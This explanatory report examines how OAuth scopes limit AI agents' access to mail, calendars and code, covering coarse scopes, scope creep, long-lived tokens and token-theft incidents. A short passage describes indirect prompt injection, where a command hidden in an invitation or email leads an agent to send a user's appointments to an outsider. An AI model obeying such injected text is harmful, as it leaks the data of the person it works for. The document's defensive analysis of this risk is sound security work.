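# What OAuth Scopes Teach About Permission Vocabularies for AI Agents

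## What is an OAuth scope, and what does it have to do with AI agents?

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give an application limited access to their account at another service without sharing their password. For example, a scheduling website can use it to add bookings to someone's Google Calendar. The application requests specific kinds of access using short text labels called scopes. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions through other services on someone's behalf. They now mostly access mail, calendars and files through OAuth too, so the scopes that providers wrote for ordinary apps also limit what an agent can do with an account.

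The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released the current version, OAuth 2.0, in October 2012 as RFC 6749. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins by describing the practice that OAuth was designed to replace. An application would ask for the user's password, store it, typically in readable form, and sign in as the user. This gave the application full access to the account. The user could not limit that access to certain data or a period of time, and could revoke it only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application. A break-in at any one of those applications exposed the password and all the data it protected.

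OAuth defines four roles for giving an application its own credential. Suppose Alice asks an agent to find a meeting in her Google Calendar, move it to Friday and email the attendees from her Gmail account. Alice is the resource owner. The agent is the client, which requests access. Google Calendar and Gmail are the resource servers, which hold the data and perform the actions. The authorization server is the Google system that signs Alice in, asks for her approval and issues an access token, which the client then presents with each request. The set of permissions Alice approves for one client is called a grant.

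### From request to API call

The agent begins by sending Alice's browser to the authorization server with a request along these lines, adapted from Hardt's sample:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=s6BhdRkqt3
    &state=xyz
    &scope=calendar.events.owned+gmail.send
```

The `client_id` identifies the agent's software, which its developer registered beforehand, and `state` is a value that comes back unchanged, as a protection against forged requests. The last line is the scope parameter. It holds two scopes, and the plus sign stands for a space. (Google's full strings also carry a long prefix in the form of a web address.)

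The authorization server verifies Alice's identity and then shows her a consent screen, where she approves or refuses the request. Hardt recommends that the server show her which client is requesting access, for what scope and for how long, and leaves the judgement to her. At Google, she can approve some permissions and refuse others. According to Google's guide for developers, the client then receives a list of the scopes she granted and should disable any features that depend on the ones she refused.

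Once Alice approves, the server sends her browser back to the client with an authorization code, which works once and should expire within ten minutes. The client exchanges the code for an access token over a direct connection, so the token itself never passes through the browser. With the token in hand, the agent can call the calendar's API, the interface through which programs use the service:

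```
PATCH /calendar/v3/calendars/primary/events/{eventId}
Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM
```

The body of this request holds the meeting's new start and end times. Before acting on it, the resource server must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. The word "Bearer" means that any party holding the token can use it, as defined in a companion IETF standard. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares such a token to cash.

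This last request is the first to include which meeting to change and its new date. When Alice looked at the consent screen, the agent may not have found the meeting yet. She approved a kind of access before the operation, a concrete action with its details filled in, was specified.

### The standard's grammar and the missing vocabulary

RFC 6749 specifies little about what a scope is. The value of the scope parameter is "a space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings", as reworded in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* in 2021. Each string consists of one or more printable characters, excluding the space, the double quotation mark and the backslash. The strings can appear in any order, and each adds a further range of access to the request. Each authorization server defines what the strings mean.

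So the standard defines how to format a list of scopes, but not whether "write" includes "read", or whether access to a calendar includes the power to share it. The scope parameter is also optional, and Hardt's sample request omits it. When a client leaves it out, the server either applies a default of its own choosing or refuses the request. A server may also ignore some or all of the scopes a client requests, as long as it reports the scope it actually issued.

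As a result, each provider has its own permission vocabulary, the full set of terms in which clients request access and people see and approve it, with their agreed meanings. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF by individuals, describes a hypothetical assistant that uses `calendar.read` and `calendar.write`. Google offers neither scope. Google's *CalendarScopes* lists seventeen scopes for the calendar alone, and their names don't make the differences between them clear. For example, `calendar.freebusy` has the description "View your availability in your calendars", while `calendar.events.freebusy` lets a client see the availability on calendars the user has access to. A developer has to look these up and can't apply what they learn to the next provider.

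In 2012 this was a defensible choice. One framework had to serve both photo albums and corporate databases, and Hardt predicted that it would produce "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations" until later work filled the gaps. The choice also caused few problems while developers wrote each client for a few known services and could read their documentation. It causes more when an agent connects to services that its developer has never seen.

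OAuth's syntax lets a provider define a very narrow scope, even one for a single event, and a later extension lets clients describe access in typed data fields instead of labels. But a client cannot request less than the smallest unit of access the provider offers. This limits how closely it can follow least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its task needs. Hardt recommends that clients request "the minimal scope necessary", but the protocol cannot check that they do, because the authorization server receives a list of strings and no account of the task. Providers use advice and review instead. Google's *Restricted scope verification* tells developers that an app that only sends an occasional email should not request access to the whole mailbox, and Google recommends that an app wait to request calendar access until the user presses the "Add to Calendar"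 button.

### Access that outlasts the visit

Access tokens usually expire quickly; the one in Hardt's sample response lasts an hour. A client can get new ones with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the authorization server. Alice does not have to be present, and no consent screen appears. The new access token's scope can be the same as the original grant's or narrower, but not wider.

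That rule limits what the client can do but not for how long. IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft that addresses this gap, notes that OAuth 2.0 has no binding language on whether refresh tokens expire, so each provider decides. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that signing out of the browser has no effect on a Google refresh token. The token keeps working until the user revokes the app's access, it goes unused for six months, or one of a few other events occurs. An agent that checks the calendar once a week will never reach the six-month limit.

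Agents are normally given long-lived access. Google's guide to connecting them notes that users must sign in again about every hour if the client has no refresh token, and explains how to get one. Moving Alice's meeting takes perhaps a minute, but the access she granted for it could still be usable months later, for tasks she has not thought of yet.

### What changes when the client is an agent

AI agents use the same OAuth scopes as other apps. For example, Google lets agents such as Claude reach Gmail and Calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and uses OAuth 2.0 to authorize that access. The developer registers a client, ticks a setting labelled "Use this client for an AI-powered agent" and lists scopes from Google's usual catalogue.

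In a conventional app, a programmer decides in advance which calls the code will make. If the app has permission to delete events but no code for deleting them, the surplus permission matters mainly when somebody steals the token or takes over the app. An agent's language model instead chooses the calls while it works, after Alice has given her consent, so the agent might use a surplus permission on any given day. This makes it important to know the grant's footprint, which is everything the grant would let its holder do, whether or not the task needs it.

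Chen and colleagues also describe a timing problem. OAuth assumes that a user is present and approves a set of scopes at the start, but an agent may work for days and discover what it needs along the way. In their example, a user asks on Monday for help with a picnic on Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather, then finds a suitable park on Tuesday afternoon and needs permission to book the spot and write to her calendar. She can grant those permissions on Monday, before anyone knows the park or the price, or she can face a request on Tuesday that is no longer clearly connected to what she asked for. Flanagan describes a series of meetings in September 2026 in which the IETF group responsible for OAuth discussed whether long-standing assumptions still hold, in part because software agents now act with less direct human involvement.

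A language model also takes in its instructions and its data through the same channel, and it cannot reliably keep them apart. An attacker can write a command into a meeting invitation or an email, and Alice's agent may carry it out as if she had typed it. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the command is in material the agent fetches, and Google warns of it in the same guide. OAuth's checks do not catch it, because Alice approved the client, the token is genuine, and the resource server tests only whether the scope covers the request. Within OAuth, the access Alice granted sets the limit on what the attacker can do.

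### The footprint of Alice's request

Alice's task sounds small. With her meeting on a calendar that she owns, these are the narrowest Google scopes that fit each step, going by the descriptions in Google's list for Calendar and Google's list for Gmail:

| Step | Scope | Google's description | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting | `calendar.events.owned.readonly` | "See the events on Google calendars you own" | Reading every other event on those calendars |
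| Move it to Friday | `calendar.events.owned` | "See, create, change, and delete events on Google calendars you own" | Changing or deleting any event on them, and adding new ones |
| Email the attendees | `gmail.send` | "Send email on your behalf" | Sending any message to anyone |

The second scope includes the first, so two are enough. Neither can name this meeting, Friday or these attendees.

Deletion is in the table because Alice cannot leave it out. Google's *Events* documentation lists four scopes that let an app change an event. These are `calendar.events.owned`, two broader scopes, and one that reaches only calendars the app itself created. The documentation lists the same four for deleting an event, so any scope that lets an agent move a meeting also lets it delete one.

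The call that moves the meeting has an option, `sendUpdates`, that makes Google notify all the guests. If a standard notice is enough for Alice, the agent needs no Gmail scope, and she can refuse `gmail.send`, the scope with the widest reach. Whether her task requires `gmail.send` under least privilege therefore depends on what she meant by "email the attendees". The same option can also be misused. A client that may change an event may also replace its guest list, so an agent with only the calendar scope could add a stranger to a meeting and have Google notify them. A person who approved a permission to edit events would hardly expect it to allow sending messages.

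If Alice does want a written note, `gmail.send` is the narrow choice because it doesn't let the agent read her inbox. However, Google's reference shows that the send call delivers to whatever addresses the message's headers contain. If the agent also has the calendar scope, an instruction hidden in an invitation could lead it to email her week's appointments to an outsider, and every request would be within the permissions she granted.

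Alice's actual grant might differ again. For Gmail, Google's guide to connecting agents uses the scopes `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. Google classes both as "restricted" because they give wide access to user data; `gmail.send` is one class lower. The guide's three Calendar scopes only allow viewing. An agent with exactly these permissions could find Alice's meeting but not move it, and it could read her entire mailbox, which the task doesn't require. In the guide's sample request for an email, the agent produces a draft that the user reviews and sends herself. But `gmail.compose` also permits sending, so she gets to review the message only because Google built the tool that way. The grant itself would let the agent send the message without her review.

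## Why are so many scopes too coarse?

Alice could not let her agent move one meeting without also letting it delete others, or email the attendees without also letting it email anyone else. These are different problems, because a scope can be too coarse in the actions it allows, the objects it covers, the details it leaves open or how long it lasts. Providers often fix one of these without fixing the others.

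### Four kinds of coarseness

A scope is coarse in its actions when it bundles actions that people would want to approve separately. GitHub, which stores software projects in units called repositories, has a scope named `repo`. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, this scope covers reading and writing code, but also managing collaborators, invitations, webhooks (automatic notices to another server when something changes) and organisations' team memberships. An app that only needs to read private code must request all of this. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* confirms that developers "can't scope source code access to read-only".

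The objects are the things in an account that a client can reach. GitHub's `repo` scope covers every repository the user can access, so someone who wants help with a hobby project may also expose their employer's code, unless the employer restricts outside apps. Similarly, no Gmail scope on Google's list lets an ordinary app read only one label (the equivalent of a folder), one sender's messages or one conversation. An agent that needs a single flight confirmation gets `gmail.readonly`, which also lets it read medical letters and password-reset links.

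Details are the values a client fills in when it acts, such as an amount, a recipient or a new date. `gmail.send` doesn't limit who receives a message, what it says or how many more the client sends. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. A user wants an agent to send $100 to Bob, but the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent may send any sum to any recipient.

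Finally, scopes are coarse about time. Like Alice's grant, a scope normally has no end date of its own. GitHub (2022) used the words "in perpetuity" to describe what `repo` allowed on its older tokens. Gmail has a few exceptions in its scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. One lets an add-on view messages only while it is running. Google can enforce that limit because it hosts the environment where the add-on runs, but it has no similar way to tell whether an outside agent is still working on the task Alice gave it.

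### Where the coarseness comes from

The most basic cause is that providers write one list of scopes in advance for all users. OAuth's syntax allows a label such as `transfer_up_to_500`, an example from Sharma and colleagues, but the bank would have to choose the 500 limit before it knew what any customer wanted to pay. Providers mostly leave such values out and name only the kind of action.

Scopes also follow the structure of the API, which may have little to do with how people think about their tasks. A resource server usually checks a scope against a method, meaning one type of call, so two actions that share a method also share a scope. An agent allowed to reschedule Alice's meeting can therefore also change its guest list. Sometimes the choice of protocol decides the scope. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires Gmail's broadest scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older protocols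 that mail programs use. A program that sends one weekly report over SMTP thus needs permission to read and erase the whole mailbox. If it used the Gmail API instead, it would need only `gmail.send`.

Many scopes are probably also coarse because one broad scope creates less work for everyone involved than several narrow ones, although this is an inference from the tasks that each scope adds. The provider has to document which methods accept it and write a line for the consent screen. Somebody may also have to review it. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* asks developers to explain why they need the access they request, and Slack's reviewers examine how an app uses each of its scopes before listing it in Slack's marketplace.

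Finally, a provider that narrows an existing scope takes access away from apps that depend on it. GitHub ran into this problem when it created a separate scope, `workflow`, for changing the files that define automated jobs. At first, it did not add the scope to existing personal access tokens, the credentials that users create for their own scripts. GitHub's *Personal Access Tokens Workflow permission* (2020) announced that the company was reversing this decision and enabling `workflow` on all of those tokens to avoid breaking what people had already built. Users who didn't want the scope could switch it off, but by default the change restricted only new tokens.

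GitHub made a similar exception five years later. It began to require a permission called `models:read` for access to its collection of AI models, but only for its newer, finer-grained credentials (GitHub, 2025). The coarse credentials kept working unchanged, so only developers who had already moved to the more careful system had to update their permissions.

A provider can narrow a permission when the change is small enough. GitHub moved one group of API calls out of the broader `contents` permission and gave users three weeks to adjust (*New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available*, 2026). "Fine-grained" is relative, since `contents` was already part of GitHub's newer fine-grained system and still bundled too much.

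### GitHub, Gmail and Slack

All three companies now offer narrower permissions than their broadest ones, but none has managed to retire the broad ones.

GitHub has several scopes that give access to information related to the code but not to the code itself. `repo:status` covers the results of automated checks, and `repo_deployment` covers deployment records. Deleting a repository takes a separate scope, `delete_repo`. GitHub made a larger change in October 2022, when it introduced fine-grained personal access tokens. The older tokens, now called "classic", use broad scopes, give access to every repository the user can access, and may never expire. For a fine-grained token, the user chooses from more than 50 permissions and sets each to no access, read, or read and write. The user also picks the repositories and an expiry date. Such a token can give read access to one repository's issues,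 which are its bug reports and tasks, but not to its code.

GitHub's fine-grained tokens left public preview in March 2025. By then, according to GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025), millions of users had made tens of billions of API calls with them. They still could not do everything that classic tokens could, and GitHub said that letting organisations switch off classic tokens entirely was a goal for later. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* no longer lists access to a company's internal repositories as a major gap. But a developer still needs a classic token to contribute to an open-source project they don't belong to, or to work across several organisations with one credential. Fine-grained tokens originally had to have an expiry date, but users can now choose an unlimited lifetime unless their organisation forbids it.

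Fine-grained permissions are also available to GitHub Apps, a type of integration that GitHub recommends over ordinary OAuth apps. OAuth apps still use the old scopes, and agents can inherit them. GitHub (2026) lists the OAuth scope required by each tool in its MCP server, the software through which agents use GitHub. Listing a repository's automated jobs and reading the log of a failed job both require `repo`, so an agent that connects this way to find out why a build failed also receives permission to change the code. By contrast, the tool that reads code-scanning alerts needs only `security_events`, because GitHub has a separate scope for those alerts.

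The server does have a read-only mode, which leaves out the tools that make changes. This limits what the agent can do through the server, but the token's permissions stay the same, so anyone who stole the token could use them directly.

Gmail's scopes separate actions fairly well, but nearly every scope for ordinary apps applies to the whole mailbox. The broadest, `https://mail.google.com/`, lets a client read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's email. The scope `gmail.modify` allows the same actions, except that the client cannot delete messages without passing them through the trash. Google tells developers to request the broadest scope only if they need that immediate deletion, and says less permissive scopes are enough for everything else. Separate scopes cover reading, sending, importing messages and editing labels, and `gmail.metadata` lets a client see a message's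 labels and headers but not its body.

Slack, the workplace messaging service, went furthest in breaking up a broad scope. When it launched apps with OAuth scopes in November 2015, a bot (an app that takes part in conversations under its own name) used a single scope called `bot`. According to Slack, this scope gave an app access to many API methods, some of which it might never need. A bot could post in any public channel without joining it and could change the name and icon on its messages. In October 2019, Slack introduced apps with individual scopes. A bot now needs `chat:write.public` to post in public channels it has not joined, and `chat:write.customize` to change the name and icon on its messages.

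Developers had to make the conversion largely by hand. Slack's *Migrating classic apps* explains that the company cannot determine which scopes an app needs, so the developer has to look up every method and event the app uses. For apps that had the `bot` scope, the migration tool starts with everything in the old bundle ticked and asks the developer to untick the surplus. A developer in a hurry can leave everything ticked, which gives the app the same broad access as before under a longer list of scopes. Existing tokens convert automatically only in the workspace where the developer built the app. Every other workspace has to reinstall it.

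Slack has required granular permissions in its marketplace since May 2022 and blocked the creation of new classic apps in June 2024, but it has had more trouble shutting down existing ones. Slack's *Discontinuing support for legacy custom bots and classic apps* (2024) shows that the end date moved from September 2025 to March 2026, then to May, then to November. In December 2025 Slack dropped the end date, a decision that its *Classic apps deprecation paused* (2025) attributes to feedback from customers and developers. Classic apps will continue to work "for the foreseeable future".

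### When the catalogue gets too long

Finer scopes make for longer catalogues, and the differences between services are large. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, collected the scopes and API methods of ten popular applications. Seven of them are shown here, with the ratio worked out from their counts:

| Service | Scopes | Methods | Methods per scope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Storage | 5 | 81 | 16.2 |
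| Dropbox | 13 | 120 | 9.2 |
| Gmail | 10 | 79 | 7.9 |
| Notion | 7 | 32 | 4.6 |
| Zoom | 47 | 184 | 3.9 |
| Slack | 84 | 247 | 2.9 |
| Google Calendar | 17 | 37 | 2.2 |

(Gmail's ten evidently leave out the four scopes that exist only for add-ons.) The ratio is a rough guide because scopes overlap. In Gmail and Google Calendar, many scopes nest inside broader ones, so a developer can request one broad scope without considering the narrower ones. Slack's catalogue is much flatter. Zhu and colleagues describe it as mostly small, separate groups with no broad scope above them. A Slack app that does several things has to list several scopes, so the person installing it sees a longer list.

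Some developers apparently think the longer list means their app now has more access, since Slack's migration guide includes the question of why an app "requires more scopes in the new model". Slack answers that the old `bot` scope contained all of these permissions without showing them, and that the new list is more transparent. That is a fair defence of the change, but it does not show that people read the longer list or can tell which permissions deserve their attention.

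*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) counted 919 named permissions in Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 and related services such as device management. These cover many products, so the figure is not directly comparable with Gmail's ten. But even a catalogue this large contains very broad permissions. `DeviceManagementConfiguration.ReadWrite.All`, for example, reaches 2,177 endpoints, the addresses at which an API accepts calls.

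A long catalogue also makes it harder to choose a scope. Xu examined 517 Google APIs and found that 46% of the methods that require a scope accept more than one. At the extreme, one method accepts any of 73. Developers can't always rely on the names to choose among them. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope that sounds broader sometimes covers fewer methods.

Atlassian tried to split its scopes into finer ones, then advised developers against using them. Daehne's *Action required* announced granular scopes for Atlassian's project tracker, Jira, and its document tool, Confluence, but the post now carries a note that Atlassian has paused the rollout. For Jira, Atlassian recommends the older "classic" scopes and suggests that an app use fewer than 50 in total. A reply in the company's developer forum, under *Jira cloud rest api integration through Oauth-2-3LO*, mentions problems found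 during the rollout. The writer, giving a personal view, thought Atlassian would probably need yet another set of scopes and told developers to use the simplest ones that worked.

Full access to Confluence's API can require more scopes than one token can carry. The second version of the API accepts only granular scopes, and a token can carry at most 50 of them. *Increase or Eliminate the 50-Scope Limit for Granular Scoped API Tokens*, a request on Atlassian's issue tracker, puts the number needed for the whole API at about 57. An administrator who legitimately needs access to all of it, perhaps for a backup, cannot get it with one token. The limit might still support least privilege in other cases, since few programs should have access to an entire API.

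### How much can splitting fix?

Suppose Google added a `calendar.events.reschedule` scope that let a client change an event's time and nothing else. Alice's agent could then move her meeting without being able to delete it or add a stranger to the guest list. Splitting scopes is good for this kind of improvement. But the same API method changes an event's time and its guests, so Google would also have to check which fields each request alters or build a separate method for rescheduling.

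The new scope would still apply to every event on Alice's calendars. Google could hardly publish a scope for each event of each user. GitHub handles the same problem for repositories by keeping the permission, such as "read issues", and the list of repositories in separate fields of its fine-grained tokens. Google does something similar with `drive.file`, a Google Drive scope that covers only the files a user creates or opens with the app, and its reviewers direct developers to it in place of broader scopes. In both cases the label stays general and the user's selection narrows it. This works less well when the agent's task includes finding the object, as Alice's does, because the user can't select it beforehand. GitHub's form for creating a token also has no field for selecting a single folder or file within a repository.

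A permission's duration also needs its own field. Dividing `calendar.events.reschedule` into smaller actions would not make it expire once the meeting has been moved. GitHub's tokens have an expiry date for this purpose, but the date is only an estimate of when the task will be finished.

Splitting a scope into narrower ones fails most clearly with details such as amounts and payees. A bank could offer ten spending limits instead of one general permission to transfer money. If it also wanted to restrict each limit to one of a customer's fifty payees, it would need 500 scopes, and a choice of four accounts to pay from would bring the total to 2,000. The fit would still be inexact, because an agent asked to pay $100 could pay $499 under a $500 limit. Sharma and colleagues add that some values do not exist yet when the user gives permission, as when someone asks an agent to transfer a quarter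 of whatever their balance turns out to be.

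## Why do apps end up with more access than they need?

Coarse scopes explain only part of the excess. Even when a provider offers a narrow scope, developers often request a broader one, or request several when one would do. This growth of a client's access beyond what its function needs is called scope creep. Developers seldom mean any harm by it. They know the product will break if they request too little access, and they usually notice no harm from requesting too much.

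### Why developers ask for too much

Suppose Alice's agent requests only calendar access when she signs up, and she later asks it to email a meeting's attendees. The agent has to send her back to a consent screen mid-task, and she may give up. If the developer had included `gmail.send` in the first request, she would only have seen a slightly longer list. The developer therefore has a reason to request extra permissions up front to avoid losing users, even though most of the risk of an unused permission falls on Alice.

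A long first request can also put people off. The software engineer Umesh Malik, quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline*, describes "two bad choices": request little and break the advanced features, or request everything and lose users at the consent screen. Malik gives no figures for either loss. Few websites seem to request more access later. For *Everybody’s Looking for SSOmething*, Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023) spent ten minutes on each of 100 websites with OAuth login, trying features such as the checkout, and none of the sites asked for further scopes. Many of them may never have needed more than a login, so this is weak evidence about apps that need more access.

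Choosing scopes is harder for an agent than for a conventional app, whose developer can list its features and work out which scopes they need. InfoQ gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's inventory to compare products and doesn't need to change prices. But the same agent might later get a request to change prices, so its developer has a reason to ask for that permission in advance.

Apps also tend to keep scopes they don't need, because nothing breaks when a developer removes a feature but leaves its scope in the request. A missing scope gets noticed because API calls fail and users complain. Removing surplus scopes requires finding out which calls still depend on each one, which Slack had to leave to developers when it split up its `bot` scope.

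Even when a developer removes unused scopes from an app's request, only new users see the change. Existing refresh tokens keep the scopes that people originally approved, so the app can still have access after the feature that needed it is gone.

### How much surplus access is there?

In October 2021, Dimova and colleagues crawled 100,000 popular websites with software that clicked buttons such as "Log in with Facebook" and recorded the scopes requested. Of the 6,211 sites with working buttons, 1,151 (18.53%) requested at least one scope beyond the minimum, as did 12.27% of the buttons. Some papers on agent security cite the 18.5% figure for websites that request too much access.

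"Minimum" here means the smallest scope a provider offers, which may differ from what the website needs. A dating site that asks for a user's age goes beyond the minimum but may have a good reason. The study counted Twitter's smallest scope as minimal, even though it let a website read the user's timeline and see whom they had muted or blocked. The 18.53% therefore includes some necessary access and leaves out some that is unnecessary. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) cites the study as showing that 18.5% of OAuth deployments request "unnecessary" scopes, in violation of European data protection law. The crawl could not establish that the scopes were unnecessary or that requesting them was illegal.

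A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring need. The researchers took 100 sites that requested more than the minimum and cut each request to that minimum, either on the provider's consent screen or by editing the request itself. On 65 sites, the login worked as before. Another 24 accepted the login but then asked the researchers to type in the missing information. Eight of those asked for it even when the researchers had granted the full request, so they apparently never used the data they had collected. That looks more like neglect than a plan to gather information. Only 11 sites refused the login or displayed an error.

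The researchers checked only the first page after login, so they could have missed features that broke later. The 65% figure also can't be generalized to all 1,151 sites, because users cannot edit the scopes in a Twitter login, and sites with broad Twitter requests made up more than two-fifths of the total.

Dimova and colleagues also compared login buttons on the same site. Of the 487 sites that offered both Facebook and Google login, 136 requested the user's birthday through Facebook and 30 through Google. If a site can serve its Google users without knowing their birthdays, it probably doesn't need them from its Facebook users either.

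Excess access can do more harm in workplace apps because one permission can cover a whole organisation. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well such apps' permissions match their purposes. They listed 8,232 add-ins for Microsoft 365 but could get usable descriptions and permissions for only 1,069 apps, including some from their own university's systems. Microsoft's store listings often omit permissions, and automated installation succeeded for only 432 apps, partly because of errors and partly because some apps requested no permissions.

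Longo and colleagues used the descriptions of the 1,069 apps to sort them into 24 topics, such as file management or online learning. Within each topic, they used three statistical methods to look for unusual combinations of permissions. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%, as anomalous.

An app flagged as different from its peers may have too much access, too little, or an uncommon design. The methods flagged Brochesia, which helps workers solve technical problems on site, because all eight of its permissions apply only to the team that installs it, a good practice that few apps follow. They flagged TeamOrgChart because it requests too little access to draw the organisation charts it advertises. The methods can also miss excess access. HubSpot and Applauz are advertised as notification tools and request access to read Teams conversations, but neither stood out because so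 many notification apps do the same.

Some of the flagged apps appear to have excessive access. The project management tool monday.com requested permission to change how everyone in an organisation signs in, and Vacation Tracker could edit every employee's calendar. The researchers inspected eight flagged apps by hand and reported that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but in their notes on the individual apps they say this of only four. They also did not observe what any app did with its access, so the 13% is best treated as a list of apps to check.

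For AI agents, the most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. In December 2025, they reported how many API methods each connector's requested scopes allowed. They compared this with the number allowed by the smallest set of scopes that would support the connector's tools, which they calculated with their MiniScope software:

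| Connector | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, smallest set | Claude, requested | Claude, smallest set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than they needed. The comparison separates scope creep from coarseness. The smallest set of scopes that would support the tools in ChatGPT's Gmail connector allowed 32 methods, because Gmail offers nothing narrower. The connector's request added another 18. (The original table labels the third row "Google Storage", but the accompanying text discusses Google Drive.)

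ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only the ability to read emails and events but requested permission to modify and delete them. Claude's connectors for the same two services requested no extra permissions, so the narrower request was feasible. Claude's Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files, although its tools could only read them. Zhu and colleagues do not report the companies' reasons. A company may have planned to add tools that make changes and asked early to avoid a second consent screen. These findings are from late 2025, and either company could have since changed its scopes or added tools that use them.

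### What happens when someone steals the tokens

Surplus access may do no visible harm until someone else gets the token. In 2025 this happened to companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot for websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to these companies' Salesforce accounts, which contained sales and support records. According to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

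Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Because the customers had already approved Drift, the attackers did not need to find a flaw in Salesforce or trick each customer.

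The attackers queried user records and support cases, requesting up to 10,000 cases at a time, and then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Permission to read support records can therefore give access to other systems if people have left credentials in those records. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the theft.

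The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. In this case, the grants did limit the damage. Larsen and colleagues explain that the attackers could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company.

None of these sources lists Drift's scopes, so how much of the stolen data the chatbot legitimately needed to read is unclear. Narrower scopes might have reduced each customer's loss, but one vendor would still have held the tokens of hundreds of companies. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports that attackers used the same approach against Gainsight and Klue, two other vendors with connections to Salesforce.

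Another case is more clearly linked to excessive permissions. Context AI offered an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026, someone broke into its cloud systems and probably stole some users' OAuth tokens. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) states that one of those users was an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access, even though Vercel was not a Context AI customer.

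According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter their Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached the settings of a limited number of Vercel's customers. Developers often keep passwords and keys in such settings, and the attacker could read any settings that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel closed the incident in October, about six months after announcing it. It warned that the original theft might affect hundreds of the tool's users at many organisations. Neither company has published the scopes behind "Allow All", so it is unclear how much a narrower grant would have limited the damage.

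### Asking later

With incremental authorization, a client requests each scope only when the user first needs the feature that depends on it. Google's advice to wait until the user clicks "Add to Calendar" is an example, and InfoQ notes that Microsoft's identity service, Entra, supports the same approach. Alice's agent would start with calendar access and request `gmail.send` when she first asked it to email someone. She would know why the agent needed the permission when she decided whether to grant it, and people who never used the email feature would never grant it.

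Incremental authorization brings back the interruption that developers wanted to avoid, and an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. It also adds access without removing any. After a year of occasional requests, Alice's agent could hold the same scopes that one large request would have given it, even though she had a good reason to approve each one. MCP also has a rule under which clients accumulate scopes.

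### Reviewing requests and expiring grants

Providers can also check requests before users see them. In the study by Dimova and colleagues, 8 of 33 login providers reviewed apps that wanted certain scopes. Facebook, for example, required a written explanation and a screen recording of how the app would use them. If such reviews reduce surplus requests, providers that use them should have fewer sites asking for more than the minimum:

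| Provider | Scopes offered | Sites using its login | Sites requesting more than the minimum | Reviews apps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Google | 269 | 3,400 | 3.06% | Yes |
| Yandex | 6 | 93 | 5.38% | No |
| Facebook | 16 | 4,743 | 8.01% | Yes |
| LinkedIn | 4 | 103 | 22.33% | No |
| Line | 11 | 375 | 46.93% | For some scopes |
| Twitter | 3 | 654 | 75.08% | No |

There is only weak evidence that reviewing apps keeps them from getting more access than they need. Google and Facebook review apps and have low rates of excess access, but Yandex has a low rate without review. Twitter's rate probably has more to do with its scopes than with review, since developers had only three broad levels to choose from.

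The hand-tested sites provide better evidence for review. About 28% of those with Facebook login requested scopes that Facebook had apparently not approved, and Facebook asked users only for the minimal ones. The researchers suspected, but could not confirm, that these sites had never completed the review. If they were right, the review requirement stopped surplus requests that the developers had left in place.

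Review will probably work less well for agents. A reviewer can compare an email app's scopes with its features, but almost any scope could be useful to an agent that accepts any instruction. A reviewer who checks an app only once also won't know if the developer removes a feature a year later.

Inside a company, administrators can provide a second check. Longo and colleagues note that Microsoft changed its recommended security settings in mid-2025 to require an administrator to approve third-party apps before employees can use them. A similar rule at Vercel might have stopped the "Allow All" grant. But administrators need to know what they are approving, and Microsoft's stores do not always provide that information. The researchers compared three ways to install a Wikipedia app in Microsoft 365, and only the one for Teams gave any information about permissions.

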